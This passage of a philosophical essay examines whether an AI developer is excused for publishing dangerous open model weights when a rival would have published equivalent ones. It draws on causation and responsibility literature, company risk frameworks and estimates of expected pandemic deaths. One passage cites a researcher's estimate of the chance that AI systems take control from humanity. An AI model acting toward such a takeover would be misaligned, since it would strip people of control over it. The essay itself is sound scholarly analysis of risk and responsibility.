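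Kagan's calculation works for people who don't know how close the trigger is. Budolfson thinks we often know enough about real supply chains to see that the trigger is too far away for one purchase to matter. He also points out that, oddly, a strict consequentialist would have no objection to eating the meat if farmers deliberately bred and wasted more animals so that no single purchase could affect anything. Similarly, each company's excuse for releasing dangerous weights gets better as more companies have such weights ready to publish.

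Kagan accepts that knowing a purchase will make no difference can remove the consequentialist objection to it. He imagines a phone call proving to him that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. His own purchase would be the 67th and would change nothing, so the only consequentialist objection left would be to side effects such as encouraging others. A developer in a full-replacement case likewise knows, in effect, that its own release will make no difference.

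If nobody else is going to publish, A's release triggers all of the harm. A usually has some evidence about its rivals' plans, so neither A nor its critics can assume that A is as ignorant as Kagan's customer. When several rivals are about to publish, the chance that A would have been the only one may be as negligible as the chance of Richard selling 18,001 shirts. But Budolfson's example has no equivalent of B's delay. Richard's spare shirts completely absorb an extra sale, whereas a rival's release in March could not have enabled attacks that M carried out in January.

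Kagan and Budolfson count only the chance of changing the outcome. A might also worry about the chance of being one of the actual causes of the harm, which can be high even when A has no chance of changing the outcome.

### When expected value condemns a release

So far the calculation has covered only harm. Suppose that A's weights would also bring the public 5 units of benefit a month, in research and useful software, and that B's would bring as much. If no rival existed, publishing would do 240 units of harm and 120 of good, a net loss of 120. If B will probably publish in six months, A's release adds only 40 percent of both the harm and the benefit. The net loss is then 48 units, and A should still hold back. If the benefit were 15 units a month, A's release would bring a net gain of 48 units, and A should publish.

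In this simple version, B's plans never decide whether publishing is better than holding back. They only change how much is at stake, until in a full-replacement case nothing is. (Defenders' use of the delay can upset this symmetry, because it makes waiting more valuable without reducing the benefits of B's later release.)

B does affect whether A's own interests can outweigh the public loss. Suppose A expects to gain 60 units in profit and prestige. That is less than the net public loss of 120 without a rival but more than the loss of 48 with one, so a release that would have been plainly wrong without B starts to seem worthwhile. But much of A's gain probably comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to B, and a consequentialist also has to count B's loss of those customers.

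By expected value, a release is therefore wrong when its harm to the public outweighs its benefits and there is a real chance that B will publish late or not at all. It is not wrong if the benefits are larger, or if A knows that B's release would fully replace it. Someone who thinks that M's victims have rights against A that no amount of useful software can outweigh will object to this calculation, but that objection would apply equally if B didn't exist.

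### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

AI developers usually ask about marginal risk instead of estimating q and d. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Zhang says that many current risk analyses rely on this concept, and cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues for it.

A's excuse is similar to a claim of low marginal risk, but the timing differs. Marginal risk is measured against what M can get today, whereas the excuse depends on what M *would have been able to get*. If A's model is well ahead of every open model, its marginal risk is high even if B is going to publish an equal one next week. If an equally dangerous model has been on a public website for a month, A can point to that model and doesn't need to predict what anyone will release.

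The result also depends on what else M is assumed to have. In a trial that Zhang describes, Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices a set of biosecurity tasks. Those who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only ordinary internet search. This suggests that AI as a whole helps novices a great deal, but a developer who wanted to know what its own model adds to its rivals' would have to give the comparison group the rivals' models. Meta's definition of such experiments includes existing AI models among the comparison group's resources.

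The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* warned that future open releases would probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments, according to Özcan and colleagues. The 2026 report, as Zhang summarises it, adds that marginal risk is hard to interpret because people comparing models often lack the shared baseline they need. Tse and colleagues also complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

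OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two models that were already open, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some biological capability, but that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models.

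The comparison with R1-0528 and Kimi K2 is good evidence for a version of the replacement excuse, since anyone could already download those models. The comparison with the closed model is much weaker evidence, because M would have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to use it. Neither comparison proves that a model is safe to release, since several models that all score close to human experts on such a test may all be too dangerous to publish.

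Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with demanding tests for a release at or beyond their level and only light ones for a release well below it. This makes sense if a model well below that level can't do much damage. But such a model can still be the most dangerous one that M can download. The framework partly makes up for this elsewhere by recommending that developers treat open weights as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted models.

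### Rivals in the developers' own rules

Some companies have published rules for what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and parts of these rules depend on what other developers' models can do.

Meta (2025) reserved its highest risk category, "critical", for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the routes to catastrophe it had identified. Meta would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" allows the replacement excuse, because two equally dangerous models from different companies can't both be the only one that makes an attack possible. The next category down covered any model that gave an attacker "significant uplift", unique or not, and Meta would not release such a model until it had reduced the risk.

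In April 2026 Meta changed its main standard from whether a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it could "substantially contribute to" one, though the older phrase remains in one part of the critical category. Meta defines a model as substantially contributing to an outcome if it is a material factor, and as uniquely enabling it if it is the "essential controlling factor". Under the new standard, Meta can't dismiss a danger merely because a rival's model would have served just as well, since one of two interchangeable models can still be a material factor in what M does with it. But Meta also relaxed some of the consequences. Its instruction for a critical model used to be to stop developing it, and is now to develop it with mitigations.

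OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

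The clause is narrower than A's excuse in one important way, because it applies only after the rival has released its system, so OpenAI couldn't invoke it based on a prediction. The condition about overall risk also comes close to requiring an expected difference of about zero. But OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition, at a time when a competitor's release has just given it a commercial reason to be lenient. And "more protective" is a modest promise if the rival's safeguards are very poor.

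OpenAI may revise or drop the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still cited the framework with a link to the April 2025 announcement.

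### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

If every developer compares its model with those already available, each release makes the next one look safer. Suppose each new model adds 5 percent to the existing risk, and everyone agrees that 5 percent is too little to worry about. Every release would then be judged acceptable, but the risk would be 63 percent higher after ten releases and more than two and a half times its original level after twenty.

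Tse and colleagues make this objection, citing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, and advise developers to check from time to time whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter limit. Özcan and colleagues similarly complain that OpenAI based its gpt-oss decision on "a moving target". Once gpt-oss was public, the next developer could count it among the existing models.

One answer is to use a fixed baseline. Meta's rules cover only "net new" catastrophes, which in 2025 meant those that nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources. The rules could therefore have stopped covering a catastrophe once earlier AI models made it possible. The 2026 version uses as its baseline what people could do with existing tools but *without* general-purpose AI. Earlier AI releases can no longer stop a catastrophe from counting as net new, though Meta still compares individual models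 with existing AI in its experiments.

The objection applies when A's release makes a small but real difference, which is much more common than full replacement. It doesn't apply to full replacement, because any number of releases that each add nothing still add nothing in total.

Small additions to the number of users can also matter more than they seem to. Suppose each person who learns enough biology to start a pandemic has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1 percent with a thousand such people and 63 percent with a million. People sometimes defend open weights by pointing out that universities already teach dangerous biology to thousands of students, but society's tolerance of that risk is no reason to think it should tolerate the much larger risk from a million.

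### How many lives might be at stake

The units of harm in the example were arbitrary. For a real danger, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimated in 2025 that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic, so in most years there might be no deaths from this cause.

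He bases this figure on COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, and guesses that these models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total also depends on how much larger the increase is and on how lethal the worst pandemics would be. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

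Greenblatt compares a world with such open weights to one in which nobody publishes any and hosted models have good safeguards. His estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is therefore for all such releases together. If B is certain to publish equally dangerous weights one month after A, A's release adds one month of risk, or about 8,300 expected deaths. Even if Greenblatt's estimate is ten times too high, A's release still adds more than 800. When the possible harm is this large, the fact that B would have published soon afterward does little to excuse A.

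Greenblatt does not conclude that people should campaign against these releases, though he wouldn't actively campaign for them either. He puts the risk that AI systems eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30 percent, and thinks open weights reduce it somewhat by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks this reduction probably outweighs the deaths. Someone who thinks a takeover is much less likely, or who doubts that outside researchers make much use of the largest open models, would see a smaller benefit to weigh against the deaths.

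In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about mass deaths. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He thinks that if someone used AI to kill two people with anthrax sent by post, governments would panic and ban open weights long before anyone could wipe out whole towns. He expects a similar reaction to a few expensive hacks. He is therefore content to wait and see, and would rather save political effort for dangers that come without early warning.

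Alexander himself raises the strongest objection to this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that a catastrophic attack might become possible before any small one happens. He thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that the hacking alone would get people's attention. A ban could stop B from publishing its next model, and governments could tighten other controls, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but M would still have A's weights.

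## Causing a harm that something else would have caused

In a full-replacement case, A's release makes no expected difference to M's victims. But M still downloaded A's weights and used them for the whole attack, so it seems wrong to tell the victims that A had nothing to do with it.

That answer is wrong if an act can cause a harm without making a difference to it. Premise 4 of A's argument, that a person is responsible for a harm only if he makes a difference to it, would then look much less obvious, since people usually hold someone responsible for a harm because he caused it.

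### Why the but-for test isn't enough

The but-for test counts an act as a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. This usually gives the right answer. Suppose Ruth lends her brother her car and he hits and injures a cyclist. If she had kept her keys, he would have had no car and the cyclist would be unhurt, so the loan was a cause of the injuries. But suppose Ruth's flatmate would have lent him a car if Ruth had not, and he would have hit the cyclist with that one. The test then implies that Ruth's loan did not cause the injuries, even though it was her car that hit the cyclist. It is hard to see how the flatmate's car, which stayed parked outside all evening, could affect whether Ruth's loan caused them.

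The but-for test gives even worse results when two causes act at once. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, describe two assassins who know nothing of each other and shoot a president at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed her, so by this test neither shot caused her death.

One way to save the test is to describe the harm in more detail. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, the philosophers Barry and Øverland imagine two rocks hitting a window together. Either rock alone would have broken it, but the glass would have shattered a little differently, so each throw affected exactly how it shattered. But with enough detail, almost anyone counts as a cause. In another of their examples, Al and Jonathan each start a fire to burn down Martin's house, and Al's fire gets there first. If Susanna had phoned Al beforehand and delayed him, the house would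 not have burned exactly when it did without her call, so the test would count her as a cause even though she plainly didn't burn it down.

Barry and Øverland therefore look for an unbroken chain of events from the act to the harm. Such a chain runs from Al's match to the ashes, but none runs from Jonathan's match or from Susanna's phone.

The shooting and the fires also illustrate two kinds of case that are easy to confuse. The president's death is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes operate and fewer of them would have been enough. The burning of the house is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the harm and another, which would have produced it, either doesn't operate or arrives too late. Jonathan's fire reaches the house after it has already burned down.

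### Fifty-one loads of garden waste

In Barry and Øverland's main example, a man called Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Fifty-one people shovel waste from their gardens into the water. The lake rises over the island, and Robinson drowns. Tom is one of the 51, and Barry and Øverland give three versions of his story.

In Robinson I, Robinson would have lived if Tom had kept his load, so Tom has an excellent reason not to tip it in. A developer with no rivals is in the same position.

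In Robinson II, the other 50 loads are enough to flood the island, and Tom knows it. Robinson drowns whatever Tom does.

In Robinson III, Tom adds his waste after Robinson has drowned. Tom's waste can't have contributed to the death, and Barry and Øverland don't think he violates any claim of Robinson's. Tom's act is like publishing weights the week after M's attack.

Robinson II is the difficult case. One way of handling it is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright set out in 1985. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. If 40 loads are enough to flood the island, Tom's load and any 39 others form a sufficient set. Without Tom's load, that set is one short, so his load is a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the 51.

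Tiefensee uses a closely related account by the philosopher John Mackie to show how motorists cause climate change. If all the world's driving is treated as a single set, no single trip is necessary for that set to produce climate change, and it would follow that climate change has no causes. She avoids this conclusion by dividing the driving into smaller sets, each just large enough to produce the effect.

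Barry and Øverland object that the NESS test finds too many causes. Suppose Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a shop window. Bill's rock breaks the glass, and Ben's flies through the hole a moment later without touching anything. Ben's throw was hard enough and well enough aimed to break a window, so it seems to belong to a sufficient set of conditions and to count as a cause under the test, even though it did not help to break this window. Barry and Øverland suspect that some legal theorists like the test because they fear that people such as Ben would otherwise pay nothing. Barry and Øverland say that if Ben ought to pay, it would be better to change the rules about who pays than to pretend that he contributed.

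The test can probably handle this case. Ben's throw could break the window only if the glass was still intact when his rock arrived, and it wasn't. Since the test counts only conditions that actually held, the set that includes Ben's throw was never complete. But we have to learn from the video whose rock got there first before we can apply the test this way. Applying it is then much the same as tracing the chain of events, which Barry and Øverland recommend.

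Tracing the chain also gives a more exact answer about Tom. If the 51 people tip in their loads one after another, the first 40 loads drown Robinson, and the last 11 people contribute nothing to his death. If they all tip at once from the same distance, 40/51 of each person's waste, or about 78 percent, contributes to his death.

### Which model M used

Whether A's release is a cause of an attack therefore depends on which weights M actually ran. The table assumes that either developer's weights would have been enough for the attack.

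| What M uses | Is A's release a cause? | Is B's release a cause? | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights, while B's are public but idle | Yes | No | Pre-emption |
| A's and B's weights together | Yes | Yes | Overdetermination |
| B's weights, while A's are idle | No | Yes | Pre-emption |
| A's weights, before B has published | Yes | There was no release | Pre-emption |

When both models are public and M uses only A's, B's weights play no part in the attack, because M never downloaded them. The attack is therefore not overdetermined, even though either model would have been sufficient. B's weights are like Ben's rock, and A can't cite them as an excuse any more than Bill can cite Ben's rock.

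If M uses both, the case is more like the two assassins. M might have each model look for weaknesses in the same network, and both might find the flaw that lets M in. Each release is then a cause, although M would have managed with either. (If M could have done it only with the two together, neither developer has a replacement excuse at all, because each made a difference.)

If M uses only B's weights, A can argue that its release did not cause this attack, which is a better defence than the replacement excuse. This argument fails if A's weights were used to make B's model, or if A's release prompted B to publish.

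If B has not yet published, B's release is only something that would have happened. On any sensible reading, the NESS test counts only actual conditions, so it excludes B's release, which makes A's causal role especially clear.

None of this shows how large a part A played compared with M, who chose to attack people. Barry and Øverland discuss only people who do harm themselves, not those who enable others to do it. Calling A's release a cause of the harm doesn't settle whether A was complicit in it.

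### The chance of becoming a cause

A video of the window can show who is to blame, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to throw. Barry and Øverland therefore propose that the reason against an act like Tom's is stronger the worse the outcome is and the more likely the act is to be one of its actual causes. If the act has no chance of being a cause, this reason doesn't apply, though others may.

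In their calculation, 40 loads are enough to flood the island. If 41 people tip waste in, Tom's chance of being among those who drown Robinson is 40/41. With 51 people, it falls to 40/51, or to 1/51 if a single load is enough.

A can similarly estimate how much harm its release will help cause. Suppose A and B publish on the same morning, and 30 percent of the people who would misuse such a model choose A's, perhaps because it runs on cheaper hardware. In a full-replacement case, A adds nothing to the 240 units of harm in the earlier example, but it should expect to be among the causes of 0.3 × 240 = 72 units. If only 2 percent chose A's model, the figure would be 4.8 units.

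These 72 units can't count as heavily as 72 units that A adds to the total. Barry and Øverland compare Tom with someone who fires a revolver, with one bullet in its 51 chambers, at an innocent person. If one load of waste is enough to drown Robinson, the gunman and Tom each have a 1 in 51 chance of killing somebody. But only the gunman might kill a person who would otherwise have lived. Barry and Øverland think his act is considerably worse.

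They don't put a number on how much worse. Let w be the weight of a unit of harm that A causes without adding it, compared with a unit that A adds. In the full-replacement case, the harm counts against A's release as 72w. Now suppose B is certain to publish, but three months late. A's release adds the first 30 units, when misusers have no other model. Of the remaining 210, A should expect to be a cause of 30 percent, or 63. The total is

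30 + 63w.

If w is one tenth, this comes to 36.3 units, most of which is harm that would not otherwise have happened. If w is one half, it comes to 61.5, and slightly more than half of that is harm that would have happened anyway. So a developer that wants to use the proposal still has to decide how much it matters to cause harm that would have happened anyway, which is roughly the original question.

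Barry and Øverland use examples to give some idea of the weight. They think that in Robinson II, Tom may tip his waste in if he has to do so to save somebody else from drowning. He may not do it just to help a friend tidy her garden, even if his load is fairly unlikely to be one of those that drown Robinson. In Robinson I, he may not tip it in even to save somebody else, since he may not kill one innocent person to save another.

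They also imagine that Tom has to get rid of the waste in order to dig up some precious stones. They say that if he goes ahead, he ought to share the proceeds with Robinson's relatives, and that if his load turns out to be among those that flooded the island, he has no claim to the proceeds and owes compensation as well. A is more like Tom with his stones than Tom the rescuer, because in a full-replacement case its release adds mainly profit and prestige for A.

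If M's machines are never found, nobody may know which model M used. When the actual contributors can't be identified, Barry and Øverland think everyone who took the risk should share the cost of compensation. The shares would be equal unless some were more likely to have contributed or were more culpable than others. If A and B were equally culpable, A would pay 30 percent and B 70 percent.

### Objections to counting that chance

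A sceptic will ask why A should care about its chance of being a cause if avoiding it helps nobody. Barry and Øverland don't claim to refute the sceptic, but they describe a judgement that he has trouble explaining. Suppose someone can still rescue Robinson, but only by placing a heavy burden on other people. It seems fairer to place it on the 51 shovellers than on 51 passers-by. But if tipping in the waste was perfectly innocent, the shovellers seem to have no more reason to bear it than the passers-by do. The sceptic could reply that the shovellers together made a difference, so it is fair to burden them as a group even if no one of them did wrong. That reply is reasonable, but he would then have to explain how a group can be at fault when none of its members is.

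The proposal is also more lenient toward developers in a crowded market. If ten equally popular models come out on the same day, each developer has a 10 percent chance of having supplied a given attacker. If a hundred come out, the chance is 1 percent, even though attacks are just as frequent and each one still uses some developer's weights. Budolfson's example of wasteful farmers raises the same problem for expected value.

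A developer could also reduce its chance without protecting anyone. Suppose A slightly weakens its model's hacking skills, knowing that every serious attacker will use B's instead. The proposal implies that A now has much less reason to hold back, even though M's victims are no safer. Glover would probably say that A had only kept its own hands clean. But A's change has some merit, because A has at least stopped supplying the dangerous part of its model, and the victims would be better off if B's release unexpectedly fell through.

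Tom's chance of contributing is 40/51 only if people tip their loads in one at a time and he has no idea of his place in the order. If all 51 tip at once, he is certain to contribute. So he seems to have a stronger reason to refrain when everybody acts together, which is strange because Robinson is in the same danger either way. One could answer that Tom contributes only 78 percent of his load in that case, but this makes the size of his contribution matter as well as his chance of making one.

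Barry and Øverland consider a related worry, that being the only cause of a harm is worse than being one of 40. M needs only one model, so a developer whose weights M uses is usually the only developer involved. Barry and Øverland doubt that being the only cause matters. If drowning Robinson took all 51 people, and everyone knew it, each could have saved him by keeping their own waste at home, and none would be obviously less to blame than a person who drowned him alone.

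### Frankfurt and van Inwagen on the inevitable

A could admit that it caused the harm and still defend premise 4 by denying that anyone can be to blame for something inevitable. Similarly, Tiefensee notes that even if a motorist's trips are among the causes of climate change, this doesn't yet explain why he should stop driving if stopping would change nothing.

The best-known challenge to this idea is Harry Frankfurt's, from 1969. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something, and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it, by manipulating his brain if necessary. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Although Jones could not have done otherwise, Frankfurt thinks Jones is just as responsible as if Black had never existed, because Black played no part in what he did.

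Frankfurt's example is about responsibility for acts, whereas A could have acted otherwise but could not have prevented the outcome. Peter van Inwagen, a prominent critic of Frankfurt, thinks that responsibility for outcomes is a separate question, which such examples do not affect. *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will* (Fischer 1998) quotes two of van Inwagen's principles. One is that a person is responsible for a fact only if she was able at some time to act so that it would not have been a fact. The other is that a person is not responsible for a fact that would have held no matter what she freely chose. Since M's victims would have suffered whatever A freely chose, either principle would clear A of responsibility for the fact that they suffered.

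Van Inwagen supports this with a story about a man who is supposed to take serum upriver to a village with plague. He gets drunk and misses the only boat, and hundreds of villagers die. But the boat hit a rock and sank soon after it left the dock, so the serum would not have arrived even if he had been aboard. The man behaved badly, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the deaths, and Fischer agrees.

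*The responsibility for the unavoidable consequences of acts and omissions* defends the view that one is responsible for a state of affairs only if one could have avoided it. The later *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (van Inwagen, 2025) defends a principle about acts, that people are responsible for what they have done only if on some occasion they were able to act otherwise. This later principle does not excuse A, which was able to act otherwise.

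Fischer's main argument against the principles about outcomes uses two assassins, Sam and Jack, who shoot a mayor at the same moment. If Sam isn't responsible for the fact that the mayor was killed, because Jack's bullet would have killed him anyway, then Jack isn't responsible either, for the same reason. Nobody would then be responsible, which Fischer finds highly implausible. And if Sam is responsible when Jack's bullet also hits the mayor, he can hardly be less responsible when Jack only stands by in case Sam fails.

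### An avalanche that was coming anyway

A defender of van Inwagen could answer that Sam and Jack are responsible together, though neither is responsible alone. That answer doesn't work for "Erosion", a case in Ravizza's (1994) *Semi-Compatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility*, because it has only one possible wrongdoer. Betty is a soldier with orders to destroy an enemy base at the foot of a mountain. She sets off dynamite in the cracks of a glacier, causing an avalanche that crushes the base. Nobody knows that the glacier has been melting and shifting. If Betty had not planted the dynamite, ice and rock would have broken loose by themselves and crushed the base at exactly the same moment.

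Ravizza thinks Betty is responsible for the destruction of the base, and most people will probably agree. The erosion would have destroyed it if she hadn't, but she chose to destroy it, and her explosion was the actual cause.

Ravizza built the case to refute another of van Inwagen's principles: if nobody is even partly responsible for one thing, or for its leading to a second, then nobody is responsible for the second. Nobody is responsible for the erosion, or for the fact that it was enough to bring down an avalanche, so the principle implies that nobody is responsible for the crushed base. In an earlier version, another soldier was waiting to start the avalanche if Betty didn't. Ravizza replaced the soldier with erosion because the principle applies only where *nobody* is responsible for the thing that guarantees the outcome.

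That change also matters for A, because it shows that an agent can be to blame for a harm without having taken the place of another culprit. Betty is responsible for destroying the base because of what she did, even though the base would have been destroyed anyway if she had stayed in bed, and nobody would have been to blame.

Stump and Fischer (2000), in *Transfer Principles and Moral Responsibility*, retell another version of Ravizza's case, in which two causes operate at once. As Betty sets off her explosives, a goat kicks a boulder loose. Either alone would have started an avalanche large enough to cause the harm, and both contribute. Stump and Fischer disagree about whether people could be responsible for anything in a fully deterministic world, but they agree that Betty is at least partly responsible here. Ravizza admits that people's judgements about such simultaneous cases are less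 firm, and that a bit of persuasion can move them either way. So the case against A is somewhat more secure when M used only A's weights than when M used both sets.

These examples differ from A's case in an important way, because Sam wants the mayor dead and Betty wants the base destroyed, whereas A wants nobody hurt. They show only that inevitability by itself does not excuse someone who would otherwise be to blame. Whether A would otherwise be to blame depends on what it knew about people like M and how good its reasons for publishing were.

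### This attack, or the fact that there was one

When A says that it made no difference to "the harm", it could mean either the particular attack that M carried out with A's weights or the fact that these victims were attacked at all. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish particular consequences from general ones by how they can come about. A particular consequence has to come about in the way it actually did, so an attack using B's weights would have been a different consequence. A general consequence, such as the fact that the mayor was shot, could have come about in several ways.

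A's argument has a problem on either reading of "the harm". If it means this particular attack, step 3 is false, because A did make a difference to it. The attack would not have occurred without A's weights, even though another just like it would have. If "the harm" means the fact that the victims were attacked, step 3 is true, and the argument depends on premise 4. Van Inwagen's principles support premise 4 on this reading, but the cases of Sam, Jack and Betty count against it.

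Fischer grants that someone who accepts van Inwagen's principles can still hold Sam responsible for his own act and for the particular way the mayor died. Brown argues in *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences* that the examples Fischer and Ravizza use against van Inwagen, once fully described, are really about particular consequences. If Brown is right, Fischer and Ravizza's attack on the principles about general facts is weaker than it looks. But this would only partly help A, because a victim who blames A usually blames it for the particular attack she suffered, and nobody in this debate has shown that A can't be responsible for that.

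The general fact may matter more for what A owes. If a hospital asks A to pay for its losses, A can reply that the hospital would have lost just as much if M had used B's weights. A could be right that this reduces the debt and still be to blame for the attack.

Fischer suggests why van Inwagen's principles are tempting. Besides the fact that the mayor was killed, there is the further fact that he was going to be killed one way or another, and Sam isn't responsible for that further fact. Similarly, A isn't responsible for the fact that M's victims were bound to be attacked by someone with an open model, because B's readiness to publish and M's determination made that true. But A can still be responsible for the fact that they were attacked.

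Sometimes an agent isn't responsible for the fact that a harm occurred, even if she affected how it occurred. In Fischer and Ravizza's case "Missile", Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it onto a less crowded part of the city. Joan may be responsible for which part of the city it hit, but she isn't responsible for the fact that Washington was bombed.

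To separate Joan from people like Sam, Fischer and Ravizza propose two conditions for responsibility. First, the agent must have acted through a process of deliberation that could have responded to reasons for doing something else. Second, the outcome must be one that would not have happened if the agent had acted differently and no triggering events had occurred beyond those that actually did. Sam meets the second condition because the mayor would have lived if Sam hadn't shot and Jack had still done nothing. Joan doesn't meet it, since Elizabeth launched the missile before Joan did anything, and it would have hit Washington even if Joan hadn't deflected it.

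Whether A can be responsible for the fact that the victims were attacked depends on how far along B and M were. If B had not yet published when M attacked, removing A's release without adding B's would leave M with no model, so A can be responsible for that fact. If M had already downloaded B's weights and prepared most of the attack, then switched to A's model because it ran faster, A is much more like Joan, since A affected how the attack went but not whether it happened.

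The test is harder to apply when B's weights were public but M had not downloaded them. If the triggering event is B's release, it actually occurred, so the test includes it and A is not responsible for the general fact. If the triggering event is M's download of B's weights, it never occurred, so the test leaves it out and A can be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza admit that the idea of a triggering event has unclear boundaries. The download seems the better choice, since B's weights could have sat on a website for years without hurting anyone.

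### Knowing about the replacement

Jones did not know that Black was watching him, and Betty did not know that the ice was melting. A, however, knows all about B and cites B in response to every complaint. Levy, in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, argues that this difference can matter. He accepts that inevitability is normally no excuse when the stand-in never acts. But he thinks that if an agent knows about the stand-in and what it would do, her knowledge might excuse her even though she acts freely.

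Fischer and Ravizza also allow such an excuse in a narrow case. Under their test, a person isn't responsible for an outcome if she brings it about *solely* because she believes she can't prevent it. Taken strictly, this would hardly ever excuse an AI company, which also releases weights to win customers.

Still, it seems to matter how the belief affected A's decision. One developer might be ready to keep its model private, look carefully into B's plans, and publish only after finding that holding back would protect nobody. Another might set its release date months before a journalist's question first makes it think of B. Both cause the same harm, which would have happened anyway. The first developer has at least a partial excuse, because it would have held back if doing so would have protected anyone. The second would have published even if it had no rivals, so B's plans explain neither its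 decision nor the harm. A company's records from before the release should show which kind of developer it was.

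## When each developer points to the other

Suppose companies A and B publish equally dangerous weights on the same morning. One attacker uses A's model to shut down a hospital, and another uses B's to rob a bank. When the hospital complains to A and the bank complains to B, each company truthfully answers that the other was going to publish anyway. If both excuses succeed, only the attackers are held responsible for harm that A and B could have prevented together.

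| | B publishes | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | Attacks | Attacks |
| **A holds back** | Attacks | No attacks |

A and B are in the top left corner of this table. If only one had withheld its weights, nothing would have changed for the victims, but if both had, there would have been no attacks. This is especially awkward for consequentialists. As Kagan says, people expect them to condemn acts that have bad results when enough people do them, but they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and neither release did.

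### The smallest group that could have prevented it

The best-known answer comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and kill him, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit says an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so neither X nor Y harms the man. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. Parfit blames this conclusion on what he calls the second mistake in moral mathematics, the assumption that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. He thinks an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

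Parfit counts only the *smallest* group whose members would have spared the victim by all acting differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, who had nothing to do with the death, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently.

The rule gives the expected answer about A and B. If only one had held back, the attackers would have used the other's model, so the smallest group includes both. The rule also works for ten laboratories, as long as any one model is enough for an attack. If nine had held back, the tenth would still have equipped the attackers, so the smallest group is all ten. An eleventh laboratory that published a harmless translation model is outside the group, as Fred Astaire was.

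The rule has more trouble if attackers need several models at once. Suppose an attack requires any two of the ten. To prevent it, nine laboratories would have had to hold back, and any nine would have been enough. So there are ten smallest groups that could have prevented the attack, each leaving out one laboratory, and every laboratory can claim to be the one left out. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue where five people stand on a platform that needs the weight of only four, and he admitted that his rule needed an addition.

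When Parfit returns to such cases, he relies on what people know. In his example, someone arrives with a pint of water for wounded men in the desert but knows that the cart that will take water to them is already full. This person has no moral reason to add the pint, because the group of helpers is already large enough. Parfit says this only about benefits. If it were also true of harms, a tenth laboratory that knew nine others had published would have no moral reason to hold back, and the replacement excuse would work for every laboratory that published late enough.

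The rule's verdict also depends on whether each company would have published if the other had not. In another of Parfit's cases, X has poisoned a man, who is about to die in pain. Y then kills him painlessly, as a side effect of saving somebody else's life. Y would not have killed him if he had not already been dying. If X alone had acted differently, the man would have lived, so X is the whole "group". Suppose A would have kept its weights private if B had, while B was going to publish whatever A did. B could then have prevented the attacks by itself, so by Parfit's rule B alone is the group that did the harm. A therefore has an excuse if it would have withheld its weights when B did. If each would have published whatever the other did, both are in the group.

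### Whether a pair can do harm that neither member does

Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, accuses Parfit of inconsistency. Kagan's unnecessary fifth rescuer comes from Parfit, who likewise says that he should go and save other people if four can rescue the trapped miners without him. Parfit gives no moral weight to being one of the people who save the miners, yet he holds that each act in the shooting is wrong because the agent is one of the people who kill the man.

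Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replies on Parfit's behalf that mere participation need not matter in either case. An act belongs in the harmful set because of its own causal connection to the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. On this view, A's release belongs in the set because it gave attackers a working tool, not because A is part of the AI industry. A company that only signed a statement in favour of open models would not be in the set.

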